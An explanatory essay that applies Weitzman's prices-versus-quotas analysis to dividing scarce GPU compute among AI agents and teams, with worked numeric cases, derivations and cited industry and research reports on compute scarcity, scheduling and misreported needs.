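# Prices versus quotas for allocating compute when true needs are uncertain

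## Two ways to divide compute among AI units

Compute is the processing capacity that AI systems run on. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and it is often measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. An organisation that trains or runs AI models has a limited number of these chips and must decide who gets to use them. Increasingly, the users are AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools, writing code and starting experiments. Every step uses compute. The allocator is the person, committee or system that distributes compute. A unit is an agent or team of agents that receives compute and has better information about its own needs than the allocator does.

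The allocator can give each unit a quota, which is a fixed amount of compute for a period, or set a price per GPU-hour and let each unit buy as much as it chooses. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that neither rule is better in general when the person setting it lacks full information, and he worked out what determines which is better in a given case.

### Scarce chips and hidden needs

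AI companies have been short of compute for years, even some that have a great deal of it. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Tae Kim that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets it. Even at Nvidia, whose GPUs run most of the leading models, researchers have to wait for GPUs. In *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, Goldman (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's head of applied deep learning research, as saying that the chief executive answers "those are sold" when asked for more.

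Agents add to the demand for compute. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day, valued at the prices charged to outside customers.

Chips are less clearly scarce in the wider market than they were. In June 2026 eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described shortages of memory and packaging that were holding back supply. By the end of November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), relayed the report that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent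 within weeks, although Elon Musk said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. Cheaper rents reduce what a spare GPU-hour would fetch outside, but an organisation must still divide its chips among its units, because its supply is more or less fixed from one day to the next and an hour given to one unit is unavailable to the others.

Allocating compute is hard because the allocator usually can't see what each unit needs. Much of an agent's compute goes into tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) explains why their value is hard to trace. A token used for planning may never appear in the final answer but still prevent an error ten steps later. Methods from game theory can in principle divide the credit for a result among the steps behind it, but the paper concludes that a working system will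 have to use approximations.

Asking the units what they need is of limited help. Weitzman pointed out that even the engineers closest to a production process cannot say beforehand exactly what various levels of output would cost. Those who do know something have a reason to distort it before the plan is settled, whether the plan sets prices or quantities.

### What a quota and a price look like

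OpenAI's internal compute budget is a large-scale quota. Fortune (2024) described a regular compute allocation that the company reassessed every quarter. The allocation came to light through a dispute over the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI. OpenAI had publicly committed to give the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured at that point, spread over four years, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it received far less.

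Quotas can also be very small and quick. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) borrows the "token bucket" from network engineering, where it limits bursts of traffic. Each agent has a virtual bucket that holds a limited amount of AI quota. An agent whose bucket is full receives no more quota until it uses some, so its best strategy is to keep using it.

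An agent has no money of its own, so to charge a price for compute, the allocator can issue credits, an internal currency that units can spend only on compute. Charging credits changes a unit's behaviour only if the unit loses something by spending them. One way to arrange this is to score the unit on the value of its work minus the credits it used. An agent that tries to raise its score will then stop when another GPU-hour would add less value than the credits charged for it. Another way is to give the unit a stock of credits that it could also use for other compute, such as a different type of chip or time on a later day.

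Pricing does not work if the unit must spend its budget the same day and only on compute, because the budget then acts as a quota. Suppose the price is 36 credits per GPU-hour and the unit gets 1,152,000 credits each morning, which expire at night. As long as more compute is of any use to it, the unit will buy 32,000 GPU-hours every day, whether the day is busy or slow.

### Marginal value, opportunity cost and surplus

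How much compute a unit should have depends partly on the marginal value of compute, which is what one more GPU-hour for that unit is worth to the organisation. This value normally falls as the unit gets more compute, because the unit does its most useful work first. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents doing optimisation work outperform humans on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, because the agents' returns diminish faster.

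The opportunity cost is the value of the same GPU-hour in its best other use. This normally rises as one unit takes more, because it displaces the least important work first. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to higher-security research environments. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses for the GPUs, but an allocator also needs to know how much those uses were worth, which is harder to establish.

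A small model makes the definitions exact. Let q be the compute a unit receives, in thousands of GPU-hours a day, and measure values in credits per GPU-hour. The unit's marginal value is 100 + θ − bq and the opportunity cost is 20 + kq. The letters b and k are the slopes of the two curves. The need shock θ is the gap between the unit's true marginal value and the allocator's estimate of it; for now the allocator knows everything, so θ is zero. In case A, b is 2 and k is 0.5. The best amount is the one at which the two curves meet:

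100 − 2q = 20 + 0.5q, which gives q = 32.

At that point the marginal value and the opportunity cost are both 36. Adding up the value of every hour from zero gives the totals below, in thousands of credits a day.

| Compute held (q) | Marginal value | Opportunity cost of the last hour | Total value of the unit's work | Total opportunity cost | Net gain to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
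| 24 | 52 | 32 | 1,824 | 624 | 1,200 |
| 32 | 36 | 36 | 2,176 | 896 | 1,280 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A unit that holds 40 thousand GPU-hours has 8 thousand hours of surplus compute, which is compute beyond the point where its marginal value equals the opportunity cost. Surplus hours need not be idle. The unit may be running every chip at full capacity, and its output is 224 higher than it would be with 32 thousand hours, but the extra hours displaced other work worth 304. The surplus would therefore look productive both to the unit and in a report on chip utilization.

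METR came close to this when it gave agents continuous access to four servers of Nvidia H100 chips and set them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents ran many experiments, probably inefficiently by METR's account, and on most runs these made up around 70 to 90 percent of the cost. Agents using two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to be making progress until METR rechecked their final algorithms and found no gain over the starting point. A failed experiment is not always a waste, since nobody knows beforehand which ones will succeed, but full use of the chips was not evidence that they were allocated well.

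The same thing happens when an allocator gives every unit the same amount. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among a batch of questions, moving tokens from questions where they would achieve little to ones the model could solve with more. This improved results by up to 24 points over giving each question an equal share.

Hoarding means deliberately acquiring or keeping surplus compute. A unit hoards if it inflates its forecast to protect next quarter's quota, but not if it ends up with a surplus only because the allocator overestimated its needs. Whole companies can also end up with a surplus. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports a sense among people who trade GPU capacity that some developers committed to renting more servers than they turned out to need.

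### With full knowledge the two rules agree

In case A, an allocator who knows both curves can either grant a quota of 32 or post a price of 36. At that price, the unit takes compute for as long as another hour is worth more than 36 to its work, so it stops at q = 32, where 100 − 2q = 36. Its score, value minus charges, peaks there at 1,024 and would be 1,023 at either 31 or 33.

Case B swaps the steepness of the curves, so b is 0.5 and k is 2. The best amount is still 32, but the price that leads to it is 84. The quota and the price again give the same result.

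Weitzman called this a "formal identity" between the two instruments, and it refutes some familiar arguments, such as the claim that prices spare the centre from having to know much. The allocator had to solve the same equation, with the same two curves, to find the price of 36 as it did to find the quota of 32. A price may be easy to post, but if it is wrong, it is no better than a wrong quota.

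The identity can fail if marginal value rises over some range before it falls, because there may then be amounts of compute that no price will lead a unit to choose. This could happen in AI work. Wan and colleagues model questions on which extra tokens help little up to a threshold and then suddenly help a lot. A unit that faces a price while working on one such question will tend to buy either enough tokens to pass the threshold or none, while a quota can leave it with some tokens but too few to pass. Over many tasks these jumps may average out to a roughly smooth curve, which is an assumption of the model here.

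With smooth curves and full knowledge, both rules give each unit the same amount of compute. They differ when θ is uncertain. Suppose θ is +10 or −10 with equal chance, and the unit sees which it is but the allocator has to fix its rule beforehand. A quota of 32 holds the unit at 32 in both cases. A posted price lets it take more when its needs are high and less when they are low, though the adjustment may be too large. Neither rule gets the amount exactly right, and which loses less depends on the slopes b and k.

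### From the firm to the agent

In his paper, Weitzman considered whether the centre of "a large economic organization", which might be an entire economy, should give direct orders or set transfer prices, the charges one part of an organisation pays another. He mentioned General Motors and Soviet industry as organisations that must keep their internal supplies in balance. Pollution was another of his examples, and readers who know the paper usually know it from environmental policy, as an argument about whether to tax pollution or cap it. The problem has the same structure here, although the units are users who know their own needs rather than producers who know their own costs, as in his model.

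Weitzman was also struck by how seldom companies used prices internally. He argued that if prices had some built-in advantage, competing firms with many divisions should have adopted them. Ford and General Motors had tried internal transfer prices on a limited scale about a decade earlier, then returned to ordinary planning. Weitzman conceded in a footnote that the inference was not strictly justified, because economies of scale or the effects divisions have on one another may be the reason a firm exists, and both interfere with simple pricing. His remark is also more than fifty years old, and Google has since run an internal market for computing capacity.

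A proposal from 2026 would take prices further down, into the workings of a single AI request. Zhu, in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, follows a request to fix a failing software test through four layers: a router that picks the model, the agent that does the work, the serving system that runs the model on the chips, and the training process that may later learn from the result. Engineers mostly design these separately. Zhu argues that all four face one problem and should spend the next token wherever this is largest:

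V·ΔQ − ΔC − λ·ΔL − ρ·ΔR

V is the value of the task and ΔQ is the improvement in quality that the token brings. ΔC, ΔL and ΔR are the compute, delay and risk it adds, while λ and ρ are the prices of delay and risk. In Zhu's example, a weaker model succeeds 70 percent of the time at a cost of 1 and a stronger one succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 5, so the stronger model is worth using on tasks valued above 20. The weaker model takes a wrong action 5 percent of the time and the stronger one 1 percent. If wrong actions are priced at 50, the threshold drops to 10. A router that leaves out the price of risk will therefore send many tasks to the wrong model while appearing to save money. Cutting the tokens an agent uses to check its work can backfire in the same way.

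Zhu's paper is a position paper with no experiments. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that also treats the systems agents run on as markets with congestion and prices, calls research in the area nascent. Zhu's central recommendation is that all the layers should see one complete set of prices. The case for it rests on a standard theorem that if everyone optimises against the same prices in a market that clears, nobody can gain from a reallocation without somebody else losing. This assumes that prices already reflect what compute, delay and risk are worth. An allocator who sets a price before the value of the work is known can't be sure of that, and Weitzman compared prices and quotas for allocators in that position.

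## How the slopes of the two curves decide

In Weitzman's main model, a producer knows the cost of a good better than the planner does, but with compute the user has the private knowledge. In a footnote near the end of his paper, Weitzman adapts the model to users by considering how to distribute a scarce good in fixed supply, such as gasoline. The negative of the user's benefit replaces the producer's cost, and the planner's curve becomes the loss from having too much or too little of the good to go round. The same algebra applies whenever the producer or user knows one curve best and only the planner can know the other.

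Google engineers Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) describe the same split in *Quota Marketplace*, an account of the internal market that allocates the company's AI chips. The people who divide the chips, they write, know the company's business goals but often can't tell how urgent a request is, how many chips it will use or whether it could run somewhere else. The engineering teams know this about their own jobs but can't rank them against other teams' work.

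Because of the switch, a price is better for compute when the unit's marginal value curve is steeper than the opportunity cost curve. This is easy to get backwards, because the usual version of Weitzman's rule, which he repeated in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), is that a regulator should choose a price when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve. That version is right for pollution, where the firms know what it costs to cut emissions. Anyone who applied it to compute and took "benefit" to mean the value of compute to the unit would choose wrongly between a price and a quota every time.

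### Deriving the advantage of prices

If the allocator could see θ, it would grant the amount at which the unit's marginal value meets the opportunity cost:

100 + θ − bq = 20 + kq, which gives q = q̂ + θ/(b + k).

The best amount when θ is zero is q̂ = 80/(b + k). In both cases A and B, b + k is 2.5, so q̂ is 32. A need shock of +10 raises the best amount by 4, to 36.

A quota has to stay the same whatever θ turns out to be. Since θ averages zero, the best quota is q̂.

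Under a posted price p, the unit takes compute until its marginal value has fallen to p, so 100 + θ − bq = p. The best price is the one at which the unit takes q̂ on average, which is p = 100 − bq̂. At that price the unit takes

q = q̂ + θ/b.

The ideal was q̂ + θ/(b + k). Under a price, the unit's compute moves in the right direction but too far, because dividing θ by b gives a larger change than dividing it by b + k. The unit responds only to the price, which stays fixed while the opportunity cost rises with every hour the unit takes. Under a quota, by contrast, the unit's compute moves too little.

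Suppose the unit ends up a distance e from the ideal amount. The gap between the two curves at that point is (b + k)e, and the loss is the area of the triangle between them, (b + k)e²/2. A quota misses the ideal by θ/(b + k). A price misses it by

θ/b − θ/(b + k) = (k/b) × θ/(b + k).

So the miss under a price is k/b times the miss under a quota. Because losses grow with the square of the miss, the loss under a price is (k/b)² times the loss under a quota. It is one-sixteenth as large if k is a quarter of b, and sixteen times as large if k is four times b.

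Over many days θ² averages σ², the variance of the need shock, so the expected loss under a quota is σ²/(2(b + k)). Subtracting the expected loss under a price gives the advantage of prices, which Weitzman called Δ:

Δ = σ²/(2(b + k)) × (1 − k²/b²) = σ²(b − k)/(2b²).

A positive Δ favours the price and a negative one favours the quota. The sign depends only on b − k, the difference between the slopes. The stakes grow with the variance σ², so a well-informed allocator, whose σ² is small, has little to lose from choosing badly. Because b² is in the denominator, the stakes also rise fast as the marginal value curve gets flatter.

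The formula also splits into two parts that are easier to picture:

Δ = σ²/(2b) − kσ²/(2b²).

The term σ²/(2b) is the gain to the unit's work from taking more compute on busy days and less on slow ones. The term kσ²/(2b²) is the loss to the rest of the organisation from these swings in use. The swings do not cancel out for everyone else because the opportunity cost of an extra hour rises as the unit uses more. When the unit takes 5 thousand hours more than usual, it displaces work worth more than the work that becomes possible when it takes 5 thousand fewer.

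The allocator's uncertainty about the opportunity cost does not appear in Δ. If the allocator misjudges how badly the other units need chips, the resulting loss is the same under either rule, as long as the mistake is unrelated to θ.

### The two cases worked out

θ is either +10 or −10, so σ² is 100. Amounts below are in thousands of GPU-hours a day, and losses are in thousands of credits a day. Losses are measured against what an allocator who knew θ would achieve.

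| Case and need shock | Ideal amount | Amount under quota | Amount under posted price | Loss under quota | Loss under price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (b = 2, k = 0.5, price 36), θ = +10 | 36 | 32 | 37 | 20 | 1.25 |
| A, θ = −10 | 28 | 32 | 27 | 20 | 1.25 |
| B (b = 0.5, k = 2, price 84), θ = +10 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 20 | 320 |
| B, θ = −10 | 28 | 32 | 12 | 20 | 320 |

In case A the unit overshoots the ideal by only 1 thousand hours, and Δ is 20 − 1.25 = 18.75. Being free to adjust its use adds 25 a day to the value of the unit's work, while the resulting swings reduce the value of the other units' work by 6.25 a day.

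In case B the ideal amount again moves by 4, but the amount the unit uses moves by 20, and Δ is 20 − 320 = −300. The unit's own work gains 100 a day from the price, up from 25 in case A, but the other units now lose 400 from the swings. On a busy day the unit's last GPU-hour is worth 84 credits to its own work and would have been worth 124 elsewhere. On a slow day the unit turns down hours worth nearly 84 to it, and other units use them for work worth as little as 44.

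A flat marginal value curve means that the unit has many possible uses for compute, all worth about the same. In case B, the value of an extra hour falls by only half a credit for every thousand hours the unit already has. If every use becomes worth 10 credits more, another 20 thousand hours of tasks that were worth slightly less than the price are now worth slightly more, and the unit buys compute for all of them. Few of these purchases matter much to the unit, but together they matter a great deal to the units that lose the chips. A slightly wrong price causes the same kind of swing in purchases.

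The slopes in the two cases mirror each other, but the wrong choice loses far more in case B. Under a quota, the organisation's average net gain is 1,280 a day in both cases. Switching to a price adds 18.75 in case A, about 1.5 percent, and loses 300 in case B, over 23 percent. This asymmetry is general. A price can at best recover what the quota loses, which is 20 here, since no rule can beat an allocator who sees θ. In the model, the loss from using a price grows without limit as b approaches zero. Weitzman saw this too, and suspected that planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer quotas to avoid very bad mistakes.

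With these numbers, an allocator should post a price only if it is at least 94 percent confident of being in case A. Even this threshold favors the price, because the calculation assumes that the allocator posts 36 in case A and 84 in case B, which it can't do without knowing which case it is in. A quota of 32 happens to be right for both.

Weitzman also considered a planner who doesn't know how strongly the other side will respond to a price, and let that response vary at random around its average. The gain from flexibility stays the same, but the loss from the swings grows in proportion to 1 + δ², where δ² is the variance of the response relative to its average. This favours quotas, though in case A δ² would have to reach 3, a great deal of uncertainty, for a quota to do as well as a price.

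### What makes marginal value steep or flat

A research unit with a backlog of small, independent experiments will often have a flat marginal benefit curve, because its fiftieth-best idea may look nearly as promising as its best. The curve is steeper where a few ideas are clearly better than the rest, or where repeated attempts soon stop helping. METR's finding that agents reach diminishing returns faster than humans on optimisation work suggests fairly steep curves for that kind of work.

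The curve for a large training run has a different shape because the run needs a fixed block of chips. If it needs 64, the 64th chip adds the job's entire value and a 65th adds nothing. *Kant* (2025), which describes a scheduling system for large AI clusters, explains that the usual way to handle such jobs is gang scheduling. A job starts only when everything it needs is available at once. Sometimes the chips must also be in the right place. According to Sivan and colleagues, a request for 64 chips at Google often needs a specific four-by-four-by-four cube spread over 16 connected machines.

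Around the size of that block b is enormous. With σ² held fixed, a huge b brings Δ close to zero, because the unit ends up with the same number of chips either way, provided that the price is low enough for the run to go ahead. But this depends on what the allocator is unsure about. Let s² be the variance of the amount that the unit would take at a posted price, which equals σ²/b². The formula then becomes

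Δ = s²(b − k)/2.

If an allocator knows that a run needs 480 chips and is unsure only how valuable the trained model will be, s² is close to zero and the choice between a price and a quota hardly matters. If the allocator can't tell whether the run needs 400 chips or 560, s² and b are both large, and a quota can go badly wrong because the run can't start with too few chips and any extra ones sit idle. By contrast, a unit that pays for chips will ask for the number it needs.

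The theoretical part of *Quota Marketplace* gives every team a step-shaped curve. In each period a team wants a certain number of chips, values each equally and has no use for more. Weitzman considered cost curves made of straight pieces like this and thought they tended to favour quotas, because a price has almost no control over the amount on the flat stretches, and prices and quotas give the same result at the corners. For example, a team that wants 32 thousand GPU-hours and values each at 36 credits, give or take 10, will take either all of them or none at a posted price of 36.

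A posted price is riskiest for exploratory work, yet Sivan and colleagues think their market at Google suits such work. Both claims can hold because Google does not post its price in advance. The system recalculates the price about once a minute to match demand with the chips available, so a team's demand can jump from zero to its maximum without pushing total use past capacity.

The unit's curve also depends on what could replace compute. If a team that is short of chips can do almost as well by having people choose its experiments more carefully, losing some compute does little harm and the curve is flat. The curve is steep if nothing can replace running the experiment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs can't replace each other and rises as replacing one with the other gets easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence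 Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for research labour and compute at AI companies, and the results depend heavily on how compute is measured. Across the paper's robustness checks, the estimates run from about 0.9 to 2.6 when the model uses the amount of research compute. They fall to zero or below when it instead uses the number of experiments that compute could run at the scale of the largest models. A negative elasticity makes little economic sense, and one of the checks uses only 16 observations.

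*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings on this question inconclusive and suggests two ways to get better ones. AI companies could give their teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the results, though that would be expensive. A much cheaper way is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute and the same staff. An allocator could ask its own units the same question to estimate b roughly, keeping in mind that the answers may affect how much compute the units get.

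### What makes the opportunity cost steep or flat

If the organisation can rent as many chips as it likes at a steady price, a unit that uses more compute takes nothing away from the others and only adds to the rental bill. The opportunity cost is flat at the outside rent, so k is zero. Setting a price then causes no error, because θ/b and θ/(b + k) are equal, and the allocator only has to charge the units the outside rent. Weitzman called this complete openness, meaning that the organisation could sell as easily as it could buy. If a company can rent extra chips but can't give up those it has already committed to, its opportunity cost curve is flat only for increases beyond that commitment.

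Rents for compute were far from steady in 2026. The cloud provider Nebius raised its pay-as-you-go rents for several Nvidia chips from October 1, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. The increases were about 17 to 21 percent, depending on the chip, according to a price list circulating online and cited in 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*. By late November, rents were falling, The Information reported.

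Changing rents don't by themselves make k steeper. They move the whole opportunity cost curve up or down, and if the movement is unrelated to the unit's needs, it hurts both rules equally. The slope depends on whether an organisation can get more chips at the going rate. In the autumn it may not have been able to. By one analyst's account in 赵's article, some customers were already booking capacity for the first half of 2028. When Nebius tested an auction of scarce chips, buyers paid 15 to 20 percent more than its highest earlier price. An organisation that has to outbid others for more chips has a rising opportunity cost even though it rents them.

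An organisation that can't rent more chips must take them from other units, which does more harm as the cluster fills up, partly because jobs wait longer. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) treats a shared cluster as a queue and shows, under certain assumptions, that the average wait grows no faster than 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. Going from 50 to 51 percent raises that expression from 2 to 2.04, while going from 90 to 91 percent raises it from 10 to 11.1, an increase about 27 times as large. This is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the length of the wait, because in tests on a widely used queuing system, the practical version of the formula overestimated actual waits by a factor of 2.3 to 18.

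Kunkerkar also cites industry reports that average GPU utilisation in companies' clusters is only 5 to 30 percent. In a cluster that idle, one more job displaces almost nothing, so the opportunity cost is nearly flat with or without a rental market, unless the idle chips fall under other units' quotas and nobody else can use them.

The slope also depends on who bears a shortage. Weitzman pointed out that when gasoline is short, the loss may rise only gently if the shortage spreads evenly over all users, but it can be very large if some people have to go without. Similarly, twenty units lose little if each runs one fewer experiment, but a job that needs all its chips at once can lose everything when a few are missing.

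### Work that has to fit together

Weitzman thought there was a fundamental reason to prefer quotas where the parts of an organisation have to work closely together. His example was a specialised ball bearing. If a large industrial organisation makes fewer bearings than it planned to use, it loses far more than the bearings are worth, because the machines and materials meant to go with them stand idle. If it makes too many, it stores the extra bearings and loses only the interest on what they cost. The value of an additional bearing therefore drops sharply at the planned amount. Setting a price leaves the amount produced uncertain, so production is likely to miss the planned amount.

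Weitzman's other example was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a set number of planes is inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others. He still preferred this to setting a price, because a price would leave the number of planes uncertain and too few would be disastrous.

With compute, the sharp change is in the opportunity cost, and a large training run can cause it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how a group of companies trained a language model with 102 billion parameters on a cluster of 63 machines, or nodes, with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. The run used 60 nodes, with three spares, and needed all 60 at once because the software that connects the chips locks up if some are missing.

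If another unit could buy time on the same cluster at a posted price, the organisation would lose almost nothing on the first three nodes, as long as nothing broke. A fourth would leave the training run with 59 nodes, too few to continue, and 472 chips would stop work. The unit would still pay the same for the fourth node as for the third. Spare nodes only postpone this problem, as Weitzman said of stocks of spare bearings.

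In the example, the neighbouring unit is the one that needs the quota. The training run would take its 60 nodes under either rule, but the neighbour runs small experiments with a flat marginal value, so its use could rise past the three spare nodes. The allocator can limit that unit directly, or reserve 60 nodes for the run and charge for the others. Once those nodes are reserved, more use by one experimenter only displaces other experiments, so the opportunity cost rises much less steeply.

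Once the run has started, the chips exchange results at every training step, so one slow node delays all the others. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 percent of large training jobs had this problem and finished about 35 percent late on average. Adding chips of the wrong speed to such a job could slow it down, which is another reason to plan its hardware in advance.

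A quota is not enough to protect a large job, however. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) points out that under static scheduling policies, jobs that need all their GPUs at once can wait a long time or never start. If the allocator splits a cluster into many small quotas, the cluster may have plenty of free chips in total while no single unit has enough to start the job.

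The comparison with ball bearings is also imperfect because GPU-hours can't be stored. A spare hour is lost unless another job can use it immediately, so giving a training run too many chips is more wasteful than making too many bearings. Much of what AI units do also needs little coordination. Weitzman excluded food crops from his argument because they go more or less directly to consumers, with no production line waiting for them. An agent that answers a single customer's question, or runs an experiment that no other unit depends on, is in a similar position.

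### The assumptions behind the formula

Weitzman treated both marginal curves as straight lines near the planned amount, and justified this by assuming that the uncertainty was small. Case A fits that assumption reasonably well, since the unit's hours range only from 27 to 37 thousand. In case B they range from 12 to 52 thousand. A real curve would probably bend over that range, so the loss of 320, though exact for the model, is only a rough guide to a real unit's loss. For jobs that need a fixed block of chips, b has no single value, so it is better to compare the losses directly, as with the fourth node.

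The formula also assumes that the unit's needs are unrelated to everyone else's. Sivan and colleagues mention bursts of demand at Google for demos and before conference deadlines, and several teams may well face the same deadline. If the opportunity cost tends to be high when θ is high, the unit buys more compute just when the others can least spare it. Weitzman gave the correction for this. In the notation used here, with c as the covariance between θ and the unexpected part of the opportunity cost, it is

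Δ = σ²(b − k)/(2b²) − c/b.

If the opportunity cost in case A also shifts up or down by 10, a correlation of 0.375 between the two shifts is enough to eliminate the price's advantage. This correlation is modest, so an allocator who sees steep marginal value curves should still check whether its units are all busy at the same time before it posts a price.

Weitzman's comparison also assumes a single price or a single quota that stays in force until the next revision. If the allocator could adjust its rule continually and units responded at once, the choice between the two would have to depend on something other than the slopes.

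Another assumption is that the unit compares the value of its work with the charge. An agent that wants compute for some other reason will not stop where its marginal value equals the price, so the amounts in the table and Δ do not apply.

Weitzman proposed Δ as a benchmark for weighing practical matters it leaves out, such as the cost of running either system. He didn't intend it to settle the choice alone. In case A, a pricing system that costs more than 18.75 thousand credits a day to run is not worth having.

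Δ also combines losses from too much compute with losses from too little. Under the price in case B, the unit has 16 thousand hours too many on a busy day and 16 thousand too few on a slow day. Each error causes the same loss, 320.

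## How the allocator's errors turn into surplus compute

Δ counts both too much and too little compute as a loss, but only too much leaves a surplus. Under a quota, the surplus comes on slow days, because the unit still holds 32 thousand GPU-hours when the ideal amount has fallen to 28 thousand. Under a posted price, it comes on busy days, when the unit keeps buying even though the hours have become worth more to others.

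| Surplus, in thousands of GPU-hours | Slow day (θ = −10) | Busy day (θ = +10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, quota | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Case A, posted price | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Case B, quota | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Case B, posted price | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Since θ averages zero, its total rise on busy days equals its total fall on slow days. The average surplus under a price is therefore k/b times the average surplus under a quota, even if the shocks are lopsided, with many slightly slow days and a few very busy ones. So the slope test also shows which rule leaves more surplus, and hence gives a unit more room to hoard. The rules differ less in surplus than in losses. In case B, the price leaves four times as much surplus as the quota but causes sixteen times the loss.

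### Surplus chips that are never idle

On a slow day in case A, the last GPU-hour of the quota is worth 26 credits to the unit and would be worth 36 elsewhere. The 4 thousand surplus hours add 120 thousand credits to the value of the unit's output but displace work worth 140 thousand. The unit uses all 32 thousand hours, so a report on chip utilisation would not show this loss.

The unit would leave chips idle only if its last hour of compute became worthless to it. In case A, that would require a need shock of −36, at which point the surplus would be 14.4 thousand hours, nearly half the quota. In case B, where the marginal value curve is flatter, the unit would still run every chip after a shock of −80, when it should have no compute at all.

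The surplus under a price is also in use. On a busy day in case A, the unit's last hour is worth 36 to its own work and 38.5 elsewhere. The unit can't tell that it has a surplus, because it sees a price of 36 and has uses worth at least that much. As long as it wants compute only for its work, it also gives up hours without being asked when its needs fall.

A unit with a quota pays nothing for its surplus compute, which it gets on the days when it needs compute least. The unit knows its work is slow on those days, and it is hoarding if it keeps the unused hours without saying so.

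### Exaggerated and understated needs

An allocator can also be wrong about a unit's needs every day. Suppose that in case A it believes the unit's first GPU-hour is worth 110 credits when it is worth 100. If it sets a quota, it grants 36 thousand hours, 4 thousand too many. If it sets a price, it expects the unit to take 36 thousand hours and posts the opportunity cost at that amount, 38 credits. The unit needs less than the allocator believes, so at that price it takes only 31 thousand hours, 1 thousand fewer than it should. Overestimating the unit's needs therefore creates a surplus under a quota and a shortage under a price.

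If the allocator's estimate comes from the unit itself, the unit has opposite reasons to lie under prices and under quotas. The table shows three claims by a unit in case A whose first hour is worth 100. Values and scores (value minus charges) are in thousands of credits a day.

| Claimed value of first hour | Quota granted | Value of the unit's work under quota | Price posted | Amount taken at that price | Score under price |
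|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 36 | 2,304 | 38 | 31 | 961 |
| 100 (true) | 32 | 2,176 | 36 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 28 | 2,016 | 34 | 33 | 1,089 |

Under a quota, the unit gains 128 by exaggerating its needs by 10. Under a price set this way, it loses 63 by exaggerating by the same amount and gains 65 by understating its needs by 10. The textbook chapter *Regulation with Information Asymmetry* describes the same pattern in pollution control. Firms claim that cutting emissions is cheap for them when they expect a fee, and expensive when they expect permits.

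Understating can also create surplus compute. In case A, a unit that claimed to need no compute would face a price of 20 and take 40 thousand hours, 8 thousand too many. In case B it would try to take 160 thousand hours, five times the right amount, although the organisation would probably run out of chips first. *Imperfectly Enforceable Pollution Tax with Asymmetric Information* traces this problem to the economist Kwerel, who argued in 1977 that the incentive to understate costs under a pollution tax has no limit. Twenty years later Bulckaen replied that the incentive is limited if the regulator holds firms to their reports, so that a firm claiming it can cut emissions cheaply has to cut them.

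For compute, this means a unit may take only the amount it would want if its claim were true. In case A the unit would still understate its needs, by about 13, because a slightly smaller allocation at a lower price improves its score. It would get 26.7 thousand hours, which is 5.3 thousand too few. The surplus is gone, but the organisation loses about 36 thousand credits a day, whereas it would lose nothing if the price were based on an honest report.

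According to *Imperfectly Enforceable Pollution Tax with Asymmetric Information*, firms comply with their own reports only if the expected penalty for each excess unit of emissions is higher than the tax. Under weaker enforcement, they understate their emissions by more, possibly without limit. Enforcement should be easier for compute, because a cluster's scheduler can refuse to start a job that exceeds the need reported by the unit that submitted it.

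In practice, exaggeration under quotas is probably the bigger worry. A unit's claim directly changes its own quota, but if hundreds of units pay the same price, one unit's claim hardly affects that price.

Weitzman expected producers to distort their reports under both kinds of rule, but thought they could not hide the truth once the plan was running if the centre could monitor output under a price, or actual costs under a quota. For compute, this monitoring is easier under a price. The allocator needs to know how many hours the unit bought, which the billing system records. If a unit buys 31 thousand hours at 38 credits, and the allocator knows that b is 2, it can work out that the first hour was worth 38 + 2 × 31 = 100 credits, and that a claim of 110 was false. Under a quota of 36 thousand hours, the meter shows only that the unit used 36 thousand. To catch the exaggeration, the allocator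 would have to find out that the last of those hours was worth just 28 credits.

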